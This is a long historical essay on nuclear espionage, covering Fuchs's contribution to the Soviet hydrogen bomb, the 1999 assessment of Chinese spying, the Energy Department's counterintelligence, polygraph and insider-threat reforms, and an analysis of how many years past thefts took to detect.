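The value of stolen information also depends on its effects after the first test. Fuchs's information on gaseous diffusion probably did little to bring forward the first Soviet test, because that bomb used plutonium, but it could have helped the Soviet Union build a larger stockpile afterwards. The United States had built three uranium plants, each using a different process, before it found that diffusion was far better than the others. A country that already knew this could put its money into diffusion from the start.

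### The hydrogen bomb

The value of what Fuchs told Moscow about the hydrogen bomb is more disputed. During the war, American scientists worked on a design now called the classical Super, in which a fission bomb would ignite a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. By September 1945, Moscow had a description of the design that included data on tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. Nobody published that data openly for another three and a half years.

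In 1946, Fuchs and von Neumann invented a better igniter for the same cylinder. A casing would trap the radiation from the fission bomb, and the radiation would heat and squeeze a small charge of deuterium and tritium until it ignited. Modern thermonuclear weapons use the same principle, called radiation implosion, to compress the main fuel directly.

Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for an American hydrogen bomb, warned in 1952 that Fuchs had known about radiation implosion since 1946, and feared that Soviet scientists might use it to get ahead. But Bethe, in an interview for an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) republished, dismissed as nonsense the common belief that Fuchs had given away useful hydrogen bomb secrets.

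Teller was right that Moscow had the idea. The documents support this, and Physics Today's *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* reports that Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, confirmed that Fuchs had supplied it.

Bethe was largely right about how useful Fuchs's information was. In 1950 American calculations showed that the classical Super, the bomb for which Fuchs had described a clever igniter, would not work. The senior Soviet scientists who assessed his papers in May 1948 called them valuable but did not grasp the importance of radiation implosion. Secrecy made it less likely that anyone would, because in the group of theorists then working on the bomb, only the leader, Yakov Zeldovich, was allowed to read the papers.

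In January 1954 Zeldovich and Andrei Sakharov proposed using a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel, but they expected a shock wave to do the compressing. They realised that spring that radiation could do it, and the Soviet Union tested the design in November 1955, more than seven years after Fuchs had handed over his sketch. The Americans had also been slow to recognise this, taking five years to get from the 1946 patent application to the working design by Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam.

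Most of this account comes from Goncharov, who worked on the 1955 bomb and had reason to be proud of it. But Zeldovich and Sakharov wrote their 1954 proposal in secret for their own chief and had no reason to pretend not to know about radiation implosion.

The papers from 1948 had a more important effect on the organisation of the Soviet project. In June, less than three months after receiving them, the government ordered a new group of theorists to start work under Igor Tamm. Sakharov was one of them, and that autumn he thought of the Layer Cake, a bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1953. *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), another history from the Russian weapons laboratory, concludes that espionage aided the early Soviet work but that Soviet scientists came up with many of the important ideas independently.

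Teller had proposed a similar layered bomb in August 1946, about ten weeks after Fuchs left Los Alamos. The Soviet papers published so far do not show that Fuchs passed this idea on. Neither design was likely stolen from the other, though an American analyst who compared them might easily have concluded that one was.

Any single figure for the net time Fuchs saved the Soviet program would be little more than a guess, because it depends on when Moscow would have set up Tamm's group without him. If it had waited until President Truman publicly ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, Fuchs brought the group's work forward by more than a year and a half. But newspapers had reported on the possibility of a superbomb since 1945, and Zeldovich's group had been studying one since 1946, so Moscow might have acted sooner. Soviet scientists also kept working on the cylinder until 1954, which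 wasted some of the time gained by the early start.

### The 1999 assessment of China

The Americans who assessed China's spying started from China's weapons programme and looked for places where American information had played a part. They had no confession or known culprit, so they could not start by listing what a spy had access to.

George Tenet, the head of the CIA, appointed the senior intelligence officer Robert Walpole to lead the damage assessment in February 1999, after the Cox committee asked for one. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), the team included intelligence analysts, the FBI and weapon designers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Walpole told them to distinguish between what they knew, what they did not know, what they could not know, what they judged from evidence and what they speculated from experience.

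The public summary, the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, does not label its findings this way, but most of them fit his categories:

- **Known:** China had obtained classified information by espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern American warheads, among them the W-88.
- **Not known:** whether China had any blueprints, and whether it had passed American secrets to other countries.
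- **Impossible to determine:** how much of China's progress came from spying, and how much from published work, foreign contacts, leaks to the press or its own research.
- **Judged:** the stolen information had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons by helping its designers avoid less promising approaches. They had more likely used it to inform their own designs than to copy American ones.

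The team was right not to say how many years China had saved, because it had no good way to estimate how fast China would have progressed alone.

The team wrote that weapons information had made an "important contribution" to China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, regardless of where the information came from. This finding therefore covers what China learned from journals and its own research as well as what it stole.

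A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the assessment before its release. Its members included General Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser to two presidents, and several weapons experts. The CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999) describes how they read the report, questioned the team, discussed the report among themselves and agreed with it. They checked the team's reasoning, and there is no sign that they gathered their own evidence.

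The panel noted that China's programme still had major gaps, and suggested watching how China tried to fill them for clues to what its spies would look for next. It also argued that the United States had usually stayed ahead of countries that stole its secrets because it kept doing research. It thought the same theft would do more harm now that research had slowed.

### Facts and comparisons

The Cox committee claimed much more, writing that spying had saved China "years of effort" and helped it build and successfully test modern thermonuclear warheads. According to Cirincione's *Cox Report and the Threat from China* (1999), the committee had heard only three witnesses on nuclear espionage: a CIA analyst, a Los Alamos employee and Notra Trulock.

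Cirincione went too far when he argued that the intelligence assessment disproved the committee's claims. One of those claims was that China had tested modern weapons sooner than it otherwise could have. The intelligence agencies also thought espionage had sped up China's work, but they said only that it "probably" had, referred to future weapons rather than ones China had already tested, and did not estimate by how many years.

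In December, scholars at Stanford University published a longer critique, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), which found several factual errors. The committee had written that no country had ever deployed a neutron bomb, although the United States had deployed three kinds. It had also listed three computer codes among China's acquisitions that turned out to be reactor engineering programs available worldwide. Only Chinese files could show whether China had blueprints of the W-88.

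The dispute over how many "years of effort" espionage had saved China was mostly about what China could have done without it, so the two sides could agree on which facts China had stolen and still reach very different answers. The committee concluded that espionage had saved a great deal of time because it did not believe China could have succeeded alone. The weapon designers who studied the walk-in's document had thought China might have, which would put the time saved much closer to zero.

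Wolfgang Panofsky, who wrote the chapter on warheads in the Stanford critique, pointed out that the intelligence agencies had not confirmed the committee's claim about years. They had not contradicted it either. If nobody can determine how much espionage contributed, its share could be large or small.

Panofsky was more interested in whether the stolen information threatened the United States. China had about twenty missiles that could reach America, while the United States had thousands of warheads. If China used smaller warheads to put several on each missile, it could threaten more cities. But Panofsky calculated that the total expected damage would fall, because dividing a missile's payload reduces its combined explosive power. He concluded that even the worst plausible loss of W-88 information was not a significant military concern.

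This conclusion is compatible with the committee's claim about time, because a country can save years and still be far behind. Johnston and colleagues had a weaker case for doubting that China would field a new generation of warheads without further tests, because China had tested smaller warheads before it stopped testing in 1996.

Garwin argued that the stolen information let China do very little that it could not have done otherwise, since China could have built adequate warheads for its mobile missiles with its own technology and facts that the United States had long ago declassified. His argument is a good reason not to exaggerate the loss, but it doesn't address how much time the theft saved, which might be shown by internal Chinese papers like the ones that Soviet scientists wrote about Fuchs's material in 1948.

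## The Energy Department's counterintelligence reforms after 1998

The Energy Department began to rebuild its counterintelligence, the work of discovering and stopping foreign spying, a year before the public heard about the W-88 case. In July 1997, its officials briefed the Clinton administration on two decades of Chinese efforts to collect nuclear weapons information. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a government working group made recommendations that September that became the basis for Presidential Decision Directive 61, which President Clinton issued in February 1998. After the public outcry over Wen Ho Lee in 1999, Congress required polygraph tests and created a new nuclear weapons agency.

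### A new office and its officers

Before 1998, counterintelligence staff worked in offices scattered across the department, and some observers thought the effort was grossly underfunded (Congressional Research Service, 2003). President Clinton ordered a separate Office of Counterintelligence that reported directly to the Energy Secretary. Its director had to be a senior FBI executive with direct access to the heads of the FBI and the CIA, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's summary of the order, *Presidential Decision Directive No. 61*.

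The Department of Energy chose Edward Curran, a section chief in the FBI's National Security Division, to lead its counterintelligence office (Department of Energy, 1998). In the W-88 inquiry, the FBI had waited months while the department investigated, then received a false account of the theft. An experienced FBI officer inside the department could recognise an espionage case earlier and take it to the Bureau himself.

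Counterintelligence officers at the laboratories now reported both to their own director and to Curran. An officer who heard that a scientist had hidden a foreign contact could tell Washington even if local managers preferred to drop the matter. Clinton also made the laboratory directors accountable for counterintelligence to the Energy Secretary. The department had to write performance measures into its contracts with the organisations that ran the laboratories, and inspect the whole counterintelligence programme every year.

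Another new office would handle foreign visits. Poor records of these visits had hampered the W-88 investigators. By 2000 Curran's staff had a classified database of foreign visitors. Employees also had to report certain relationships, but the Energy Department admitted that its counterintelligence office had not explained this rule as well as it had hoped.

In June 1999 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called the department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" and urged that a more independent agency run the nuclear weapons work. Congress then changed the structure again by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration, which opened inside the department on 1 March 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service. The new agency had its own counterintelligence office, and Curran expected to lose any real authority over the officers at the laboratories. The Secretary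 proposed to avoid this by putting him in charge of both counterintelligence offices.

Doubts about having two offices persisted, and in 2006 Congress agreed to merge them. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Reform at the Department of Energy* (2009) also describes how the department recombined counterintelligence and foreign intelligence, which Clinton had deliberately separated.

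### The Redmond panel

In late 1999 the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence sent a small team to review the reforms. Paul Redmond, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, led the team. The committee's *Report of the Redmond Panel* (2000) calls the reforms "a good but inconsistent start".

The team thought Curran was an excellent choice. He was hiring capable investigators, and the laboratories were working well with the FBI. The inspections impressed the team most. A dozen retired FBI, CIA and military intelligence officers carried them out, and they had already found weaknesses in the laboratories' programmes and suggested remedies.

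The department's own progress reports were less useful. Redmond's team found that officials counted a measure as "implemented" once they had ordered it. In September 1999, for example, they claimed to have implemented a recommendation that the laboratories contact every employee who had met people from sensitive countries. The laboratories knew about the recommendation but had not yet carried it out.

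The team also found that nobody had fixed a security gap that the department's oversight office discovered in 1994 and reported to the department and to Congress. The gap let people at Los Alamos move classified data to an unclassified computer, as Lee did in 1993 and 1994.

The team observed that in many espionage cases, different people had each known something worrying about the spy, but nobody had combined the information until after the arrest. The laboratories still relied on personal contacts to share such information. Field offices in Albuquerque and Oakland refused to share relevant information from personnel files, and Curran's office did not hear when an employee lost a security clearance. At Livermore, the counterintelligence chief learned about some of the laboratory's most secret work for the intelligence agencies only "by mistake" or "by accident".

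Computer monitoring had barely begun. Employees sent hundreds of thousands of internal e-mails a day and tens of thousands to outside addresses, and several thousand system administrators had very wide access. Some laboratories scanned e-mail for suspicious keywords, but it was too early to tell whether this worked. Curran's office wanted to test more sophisticated software but faced legal objections about privacy. Keyword scanning might catch a careless employee but would have missed Lee's transfers.

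The reforms also did little at first to prevent embarrassing lapses. In June 2000, after hard drives went missing at Los Alamos, the advisory board's chairman complained that the department had largely ignored the security steps his panel recommended a year earlier, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

### What a polygraph can find

A polygraph records physical reactions such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The Energy Department hoped that regular tests would expose spies nobody yet suspected, and so shorten the time between a theft and its discovery, even when the theft had left no other trace.

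The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, most of them about mock crimes. In these studies the test distinguished lies from truth much better than chance but far from perfectly. An examiner investigating a specific crime can ask quite precise questions, such as whether someone took a particular file home yesterday. Screening questions have to be vaguer, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and an honest employee may be unsure of the answer. The council therefore expected screening to be less accurate than the studies suggested.

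To show what screening might achieve, the council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It gave the polygraph an accuracy index of 0.90, which was better than the research justified. (If one picked a spy and a loyal employee at random, the spy would have the more suspicious result nine times out of ten.) Examiners still have to decide how strong a reaction counts as failing:

| | Sensitive setting | Tolerant setting |
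|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Likelihood ratio of a failed test | 5 | 51 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The first two rows are the council's figures, and the other two follow from them. On the sensitive setting, a failed test multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by five, but those odds started at only 1 to 999, so about 199 of every 200 people who fail are loyal. On the tolerant setting, nearly all the loyal employees pass, but so do eight of the ten spies. No setting avoids both problems, because nervousness doesn't reliably distinguish liars from honest people.

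The actual number of spies may also be far lower than ten in 10,000. If there were only one, about 1,600 loyal employees would still fail at the sensitive setting, which would have an 80 per cent chance of catching the spy.

Doctors also use imperfect tests to screen for rare diseases, but they can usually follow up a positive result with a better test. The council noted that no such test exists for spies. Investigators would have to look into everyone who failed the polygraph, and they might find no evidence even against someone who was guilty. Spies may also be able to learn how to beat the polygraph, so the people an agency most wants to catch could be the most likely to pass.

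The department's polygraph programme, like some others in the government, failed only a small percentage of the people it tested. The National Research Council concluded that such programmes "should not be counted on for detection". It thought they might still deter some spies and persuade others to confess, but warned that agencies could relax their other precautions if they trusted the polygraph too much.

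Redmond's team had called the polygraph an essential part of counterintelligence, though it accepted that the results were not definitive. The council had much better evidence about accuracy, so the team's case now rests mainly on deterrence. Deterrence depends on employees believing in the test, and scientists at Sandia had already written a paper arguing that it did not work.

### Recruitment and trust

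Many laboratory employees hated the polygraph tests. Some at Livermore wore buttons reading "JUST SAY NO TO THE POLYGRAPH", and others told Redmond's team that they had been trusted to win the Cold War but were no longer trusted. Several predicted that scientists would leave for Silicon Valley and that the department would no longer be able to look after the country's nuclear weapons. Employees also worried about what would happen to loyal people who failed, and the team shared that concern.

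One senior department official replied that scientists were already hard to recruit in such a strong economy, "so what's the difference?" This is a poor argument, because a laboratory that struggles to hire has more reason to avoid driving people away.

Redmond's team pointed out that the National Security Agency employed some of the world's best mathematicians, who accepted the polygraph because it had been part of the job from their first day. The laboratories were imposing it on people who had worked for years without it. The comparison suggests that resentment at the laboratories might fade as new staff arrived, but it leaves out any good mathematicians who never applied to the agency because of the test.

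In December 1999 the Energy Secretary announced that he would cut the number of employees facing the polygraph to about 800. At the council's sensitive setting, about 128 loyal people in a group of 800 would fail, compared with about 2,080 if the department tested all 13,000 laboratory employees. At the tolerant setting, only about three of the 800 would fail.

There is little evidence that the reforms drove scientists away. Employees told Redmond's team about their fears, but the team did not count resignations. Witkowsky wrote in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security* that the turmoil after the Lee case and the missing drives had put the laboratories' vitality at risk, which, like the employees' fears, concerns what might happen later.

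Losing employees' trust could also make spies harder to catch. Counterintelligence officers need scientists to tell them about odd requests from foreign contacts or a colleague's strange behaviour, and scientists who feel like suspects may keep quiet. The panel thought the training that might have won them over had "failed dismally". One laboratory manager said some of the material from Washington was so bad that it was embarrassing.

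### The insider threat programme

In 2011, after an Army intelligence analyst leaked classified information, President Obama ordered every agency to set up a programme against insider threats, meaning harm by people with authorised access. The Energy Department started its programme in 2014. By 2022 the programme had to cover more than 13,000 federal employees and over 120,000 contract workers.

A new Analysis and Referral Center would collect information from personnel offices, security staff, computer monitoring and counterintelligence officers. If it worked, warning signs would no longer be scattered across separate offices, the problem Redmond's team had described. Software that recorded what people did on classified networks would supply some of those signs.

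The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department still had not met seven of the government's 26 minimum standards. The office's *Nuclear Security* (2023) reports that the software did not cover all of the department's classified networks. Officials did not know how many stand-alone classified networks the department had, so they could not tell how many networks the software missed.

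The department had also split the programme between its security office, which supplied the official in charge, and its counterintelligence office, which ran the center. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023) made six recommendations. According to GAO, the inspectors found that the official in charge could not see the center's referrals. Counterintelligence officers had a reasonable motive for restricting access, because a leak could ruin an investigation, but the restriction denied the official some of the programme's most important information.

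Outside reviewers had made about 50 findings and recommendations since 2015, and the department did not formally track what it had done about them. Department officials told reviewers from NASA that written documentation was unnecessary because the staff already knew what to do, and that more documentation might lead to more accountability. NASA ended its review in 2021 for lack of progress.

By spring 2026 the department had done enough for GAO to close five of its seven recommendations. A revised order of December 2024 placed the center within the insider threat programme and required it to report to the official in charge. The department had partly addressed the other two, which concerned tracking reviewers' findings and identifying the resources the programme needed.

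GAO closed four of the five largely because of what the new order requires. That is progress, but Redmond's team had warned in 2000 against treating an instruction as proof that anyone had followed it. None of the seven recommendations specifically concerned the unmonitored networks, so closing the recommendations does not show that the software now covers those networks.

### How later cases began

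Roy Lynn Oakley was a labourer who helped contractors dismantle a closed uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In 2006 he smuggled out six pieces of equipment, including tubes for separating uranium by gaseous diffusion. He was supposed to have broken them up, so nobody was likely to miss them. He phoned French consulates in Atlanta and Chicago and the French embassy in Washington, offering to sell them. The French turned him down and told the FBI, according to CBS News' *FBI Sting Nabs Janitor Selling Nuke Parts*. In January 2007 he sold the parts to an undercover agent for $200,000, and he later accepted a plea deal with a six-year sentence.

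Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist, left Los Alamos in 1988. For years he lobbied Congress to support his ideas about laser fusion, and he repeatedly threatened to work for another country if lawmakers refused to hear him. In late 2007 he visited and e-mailed the Venezuelan embassy in Washington. The following March he met "Luis Jimenez", an undercover agent he believed was a Venezuelan official, and offered to help Venezuela build nuclear weapons. He later gave Jimenez classified information about weapons, including their yields.

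The Department of Justice's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum as to Defendant Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni* (2015) goes straight from the embassy visit to the meetings with Jimenez and does not explain how the FBI found out about Mascheroni. The government did not accuse Venezuela of seeking or receiving any secrets. In 2015 a judge sentenced Mascheroni to five years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Scientist Sentenced to Prison* (2015). His wife, who had worked at the laboratory until 2010, had already received a year and a day for her part in the plan.

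Charles Eccleston had worked for the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which dismissed him in 2010. In 2013 he walked into a foreign embassy in Manila and offered to sell the e-mail accounts of more than 5,000 government energy employees. The Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Employee Sentenced to Prison* does not name the country or say who told the FBI. Undercover agents later posed as that country's representatives, so the embassy may well have helped.

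Eccleston sold the agents about 1,200 addresses, which turned out to be public. In January 2015 he sent about 80 Energy Department employees an e-mail with a link that he believed would infect their computers. The FBI had supplied the link, which was harmless. He received 18 months in prison.

There is no sign that the new monitoring exposed any of these men. A foreign government's tip exposed Oakley, and Mascheroni and Eccleston were discovered around the time they approached an embassy. Undercover agents then gathered the evidence. These cases are a weak test of the department's computer monitoring, however, because Mascheroni and Eccleston had left their jobs years earlier and Oakley stole hardware.

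The FBI detected all three within months of their approaches because they had secrets to sell but no buyer, and so had to contact strangers, any of whom could report them. A spy like Klaus Fuchs, who already had a courier, would not have needed to telephone an embassy. These stings are therefore good evidence that the FBI can catch amateurs looking for a buyer, but very weak evidence that it would catch a spy recruited and trained by a foreign service. Even Mascheroni may have had earlier, undetected contacts. In a recorded conversation, he told his wife that Argentines had once visited him in Albuquerque, which prosecutors took as a sign of previous secret dealings with foreign officials.

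Counterintelligence staff can also become a security concern. William Cleveland, a former FBI agent, worked in counterintelligence at Livermore until April 2003. He resigned the day after authorities arrested Katrina Leung, an FBI informant with whom he had reportedly had a relationship. They suspected Leung of also working for China but never charged her with espionage. An FBI investigation uncovered the problem, and the Bureau gave Livermore no indication that any of the laboratory's secrets had leaked.

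### Deterrence or blindness

Redmond's team ended its report by proposing to judge the reforms by "their future success in catching spies". By that test, a programme that deterred every spy would fail just like one that detected none, because neither would catch anyone.

The number of spies an agency can expect to catch is the number at work multiplied by the chance of catching each one. It can expect one case from two spies who each have a 50 per cent chance of being caught, or from twenty who each have a 5 per cent chance. The public sees only the one case, and cannot distinguish between these situations without knowing either how many spies there were or how likely the agency was to catch them.

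An agency could measure how often its monitors catch insider theft by asking trusted employees to secretly copy marked files. A decade without a detected theft would be reassuring only if the monitors caught most of these attempts. The Energy Department's oversight office was already staging mock attacks on the laboratories' computers in 2000, but those simulated attacks from outside rather than theft by someone with a password.

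The incidents the department reports are mostly mistakes, such as employees sending classified information over unclassified systems or leaving secure areas unattended. In 2017 it counted about 250 incidents and considered about 100 of them serious. People don't usually hide mistakes as carefully as a spy would hide espionage, so these figures are a poor guide to how many spies the department would notice.

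The Energy Department's audits give some evidence of gaps in what it could detect. In 2023 it had classified networks that it did not monitor, and it could not determine how many there were. Nobody has published a comparable measure of how many people the reforms deterred.

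## Why most of these losses surfaced years late

Across eleven cases of known or suspected theft, the median delay before detection was about seven years. Investigators seem to have detected two of the thefts within months, but they took about twenty years to detect Melita Norwood's.

One of the eleven involves Peter Lee, a scientist who had worked at Los Alamos. On a trip to China in January 1985, he gave Chinese nuclear scientists classified information about using lasers to simulate thermonuclear explosions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FBI began investigating him in 1990, and he admitted the disclosure in December 1997. The government did not charge him with espionage, partly because it had declassified the laser work in 1993.

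The "first signal" in the table is the earliest information in the owner's hands that could have led investigators to the theft.

| Case | First theft | First signal | Sound evidence | Lag | Person identified | Public | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | 1941 | 1946 | 1947–49 | 6–8 years | 1949 | 1950 | Decrypted telegrams |
| Theodore Hall | 1944 | 1946 | 1949–50 | 5–6 years | 1949–50 | 1995 | Decrypted telegrams |
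| Russell McNutt | 1944 | 1946 | 1947–52 | 3–8 years | By 2009 | 2009 | Telegrams, then a former KGB officer's notes |
| Alan Nunn May | 1945, perhaps 1943 | 1945 | 1945 | Months, perhaps 2 years | 1945 | 1946 | Defector |
| Melita Norwood | 1940s | Unknown | 1965 | About 20 years | 1965 | 1999 | MI5 inquiry, then a KGB archivist's notes |
| George Koval | 1944 | Unknown | 1950s | 6–15 years | 1950s | 2007 | FBI inquiry, then a Russian honour |
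| Oscar Seborer | 1944, perhaps 1943 | 1954 | 1955 | 10–12 years | 1955 | 2019 | FBI informant |
| W-70 warhead | Late 1970s | Within months | Within months | Months | Suspect by 1982, never charged | 1990 | Unclear |
| Peter Lee | 1985 | 1990 | By 1997 | 5–13 years | 1990 | 1997 | FBI inquiry and confession |
| W-88 warhead | 1984–88, disputed | Spring 1995 | Summer 1995 | 7–11 years | Nobody | 1999 | Walk-in's document |
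| Wen Ho Lee's file copying | 1993 | 1993 | 1999 | 5–6 years | 1999 | 1999 | Computer records |

The median uses the midpoint of each range. For the three spies mentioned in the telegrams, the first signal dates from December 1946, when codebreakers first read part of a message about the Manhattan Project.

Some of the dates are disputed. The Energy Department put the W-88 loss between 1984 and 1988, while the Cox committee put it between 1984 and 1992, which would mean the loss could have surfaced after as little as three years. The department's range is better supported. Thompson and Lieberman explain that it rests partly on the dates of the leaked information. The Chinese document containing the W-88 details was dated 1988, so unless that date is false, China had them by that year. The theft may even have happened before 1984.

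The FBI's W-70 inquiry had probably begun by 1982, not 1986. According to the Congressional Research Service, Wen Ho Lee said he had not known about the inquiry when he called the suspect in 1982.

The date McNutt's espionage was detected depends on whether detection means discovering the theft or identifying the thief. The telegrams showed that someone codenamed FOGEL was supplying atomic information. According to the National Security Agency, by 1952 codebreakers had at least partly read almost every breakable New York message from 1944 and 1945. They had therefore probably discovered the theft within eight years, but more than fifty years passed before anyone outside Russia could identify FOGEL as McNutt.

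### Time without a signal and time after one

A lag has two parts:

detection lag = time from theft to first signal + time from first signal to sound evidence

Six of the cases have dates firm enough to separate them:

| Case | Without a signal | From signal to sound evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| Hall | 2 years | 3 or 4 years |
| Seborer | 10 to 11 years | 10 months |
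| Peter Lee | 5 years | Up to 8 years |
| W-88 | 7 to 11 years | A few months |
| Wen Ho Lee's copying | Months at most | 5½ years |

Codebreakers needed years of hard work to read the messages about Fuchs and Hall, so some of the delay was unavoidable. But Army intelligence waited more than eight months after reading the first atomic message before telling the FBI about the decrypted telegrams. Another year passed before the FBI's Robert Lamphere began working regularly with the codebreakers. Some of that delay could have been avoided, since Lamphere's findings helped the codebreakers read more.

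Wen Ho Lee's copying is the only one of the six cases in which most of the delay was clearly wasted time. In the W-88 case, the government had no sign of a loss for years, then found sound evidence within months. The FBI then wasted almost three years looking for the wrong kind of theft.

### What caused the delays

Detection came late mainly because the rival held the evidence. For example, the only known papers that connect McNutt with the name FOGEL were in KGB files. Wen Ho Lee's copying is the exception, since the laboratory's own computers had recorded it.

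Figures on espionage in general also suggest that detection often depends on evidence from the other side. *Treason 101*, an undated security-awareness page from an Energy Department website, says that about half of the Americans with security clearances arrested for espionage were caught through a defector, agent or friend inside the foreign intelligence service. The page does not explain the basis for this figure, so it is only a rough guide.

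A rival's progress can also be hard to interpret. Investigators could not tell from China's tests from 1992, for example, whether it had stolen the W-88 design. Such ambiguity causes delay only when investigators lack better evidence. It doesn't explain the W-70 case, because the government learned of that theft years before China tested a neutron bomb in 1988.

Sometimes the owner of the secrets had a warning and did not act on it. From April 1994, the FBI could have searched Wen Ho Lee's files, but his case got little attention even after a full investigation began in 1996. For much of that investigation, the FBI's Albuquerque office ranked it last among its foreign intelligence cases, according to the Attorney General's Review Team. Foreign intelligence was the office's fourth-lowest priority. Headquarters sent two agents to help with the case, but the office gave both of them other work.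 In August 1997 the FBI's director told the Energy Department not to keep Lee's access to secrets for the sake of the investigation, but Lee retained it until December 1998.

The FBI had no sign of Seborer's spying until 1954, and its informant then learned the story within ten months, so inaction does not explain why his case surfaced late.

Secrecy kept the evidence against Hall from the public for more than forty years, but it delayed investigators much less. Secrecy also made it harder to collect evidence that a court would accept. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, point out that before 1978 the government could get a court's permission for a wiretap only by explaining in open court why the stolen information mattered. This explanation might have confirmed to a foreign buyer that the information was genuine. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act created a court that hears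 such requests in private.

Wen Ho Lee had signed a consent form that anyone could have found by asking his division, so secrecy had little to do with the delay in searching his files.

Missing records mostly delayed the search for a suspect. They hampered the W-88 investigators, and Thompson and Lieberman describe the Energy Department's employee records as "spotty at best". But the Fuchs investigators had the papers they needed to match the leaked information to Fuchs, who had handled it.

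### Why Nunn May's case was quick

These obstacles didn't delay the Nunn May case for long, because Igor Gouzenko's papers came from the Soviet embassy while the operation was still under way. Investigators didn't have to infer a theft from a weapons test or spend years working out a codebook.

Much of the timing of these discoveries was luck. If Moscow had recalled Gouzenko a year earlier, he would have had no papers about Nunn May's move to London in 1945.

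Even this defection did not expose everyone it implicated. It led investigators to a notebook with Fuchs's name in it, but nobody followed up that lead in time.

### How long American spies have lasted

Nuclear cases are too few to show how long spies usually last. The Defense Department has a larger collection of espionage cases, kept by a research centre it founded after discovering that the Navy radioman John Walker had spied for about 20 years. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, used this collection to study 209 Americans who had committed or attempted espionage or related offences since 1947. About 44 per cent either never passed any information or spied for less than a year, and 27 per cent spied for five years or more.

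The proportion of long careers has fallen, which Herbig calls heartening. The last column is calculated from her figures:

| Began spying | Stopped before passing anything | Spied for 5 years or more | Share of those who passed information who spied for 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 6 of 68 (9%) | 25 of 68 (37%) | 40% |
| 1980–1989 | 29 of 74 (39%) | 19 of 74 (26%) | 42% |
| 1990–2015 | 19 of 67 (28%) | 12 of 67 (18%) | 25% |

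Long spying careers made up a smaller share of cases in the 1980s because many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and failed at once. But people who did get information out were about as likely to last five years as before, and the number of long careers beginning each year rose from fewer than one to about two.

The lower figure since 1990 may be partly an illusion, because recent spies have had less time to be caught. Suppose two people start spying every year, and the authorities catch one at once and the other after 15 years. If a researcher stops collecting cases in 2015, the data will include everyone who started before 1980, half of whom had long careers. Of those who started from 1990 to 2015, the data will include all 26 of the short careers but only the 11 long ones that began by 2000. The share of long careers will appear to have fallen from 50 per cent to 30, even though the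 true share is still 50.

Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019), in *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, largely avoided this problem by choosing their cases by date of arrest. They studied 83 people who had taken material from the Defense Department, and could measure the time from the start of the activity to arrest for 79 of them. It was two years or less for 32 people (41 per cent) and more than ten years for 11, although they write in their summary that most of these careers lasted less than two years.

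A spying career can also be much shorter than the time it takes to catch the spy. In 1996, Robert Lipka, who had worked for the National Security Agency, was arrested 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence, according to *Treason 101*. Counting only his active years would make his case look much quicker to detect than it was.

The spies arrested most quickly were mostly amateurs. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier study of 150 cases, found that 36 of the 39 people stopped before they could pass anything had volunteered. All but one of the spies in the study who had been recruited by a foreign intelligence service passed information. Security checks did not reliably catch people who were already spying, and at least six were rescreened while spying and kept their clearances.

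Taylor and Snow, who studied 139 Americans charged with spying, found that 23 per cent of those caught between 1945 and 1977 were caught on their first attempt, compared with 38 per cent from 1978 on. They partly credit the 1978 surveillance law. The law probably helped, but the wave of inept volunteers would have raised the figure anyway. The government had also become more willing to prosecute spies in open court, so failed attempts from earlier years are more likely to be missing from public records.

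Coworkers and relatives sometimes noticed the first signs. Jaros and colleagues found that somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in 32 of their 83 cases, and somebody reported it in 23. In the other nine, a further search of the records would not have helped unless someone who had noticed something spoke up.

### The cases nobody has found

None of these figures include undetected thefts. Herbig and Wiskoff also had to leave out spies whose cases are still classified and many whom the government identified but chose not to prosecute.

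In 1990, a historian using public sources could have listed only two of the seven Soviet spies in the first table, Fuchs and Nunn May. The other five cases became public between 1995 and 2019. If we take the middle of each range, the median detection lag for those five is between ten and eleven years. Fuchs's lag was about seven years, and Nunn May's was probably only months. The historian would therefore have concluded that detection was much quicker than it was. A list compiled today may have the same fault, because the thefts that are hardest to detect are the most likely to be missing from it.

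The eleven cases are also biased in the other direction, toward long lags, because historians study spies like Fuchs more than attempts that the FBI stopped in the first month. Adding Roy Lynn Oakley, Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni and Charles Eccleston, whom the FBI detected within months, would lower the median lag from seven years to about five and a half.

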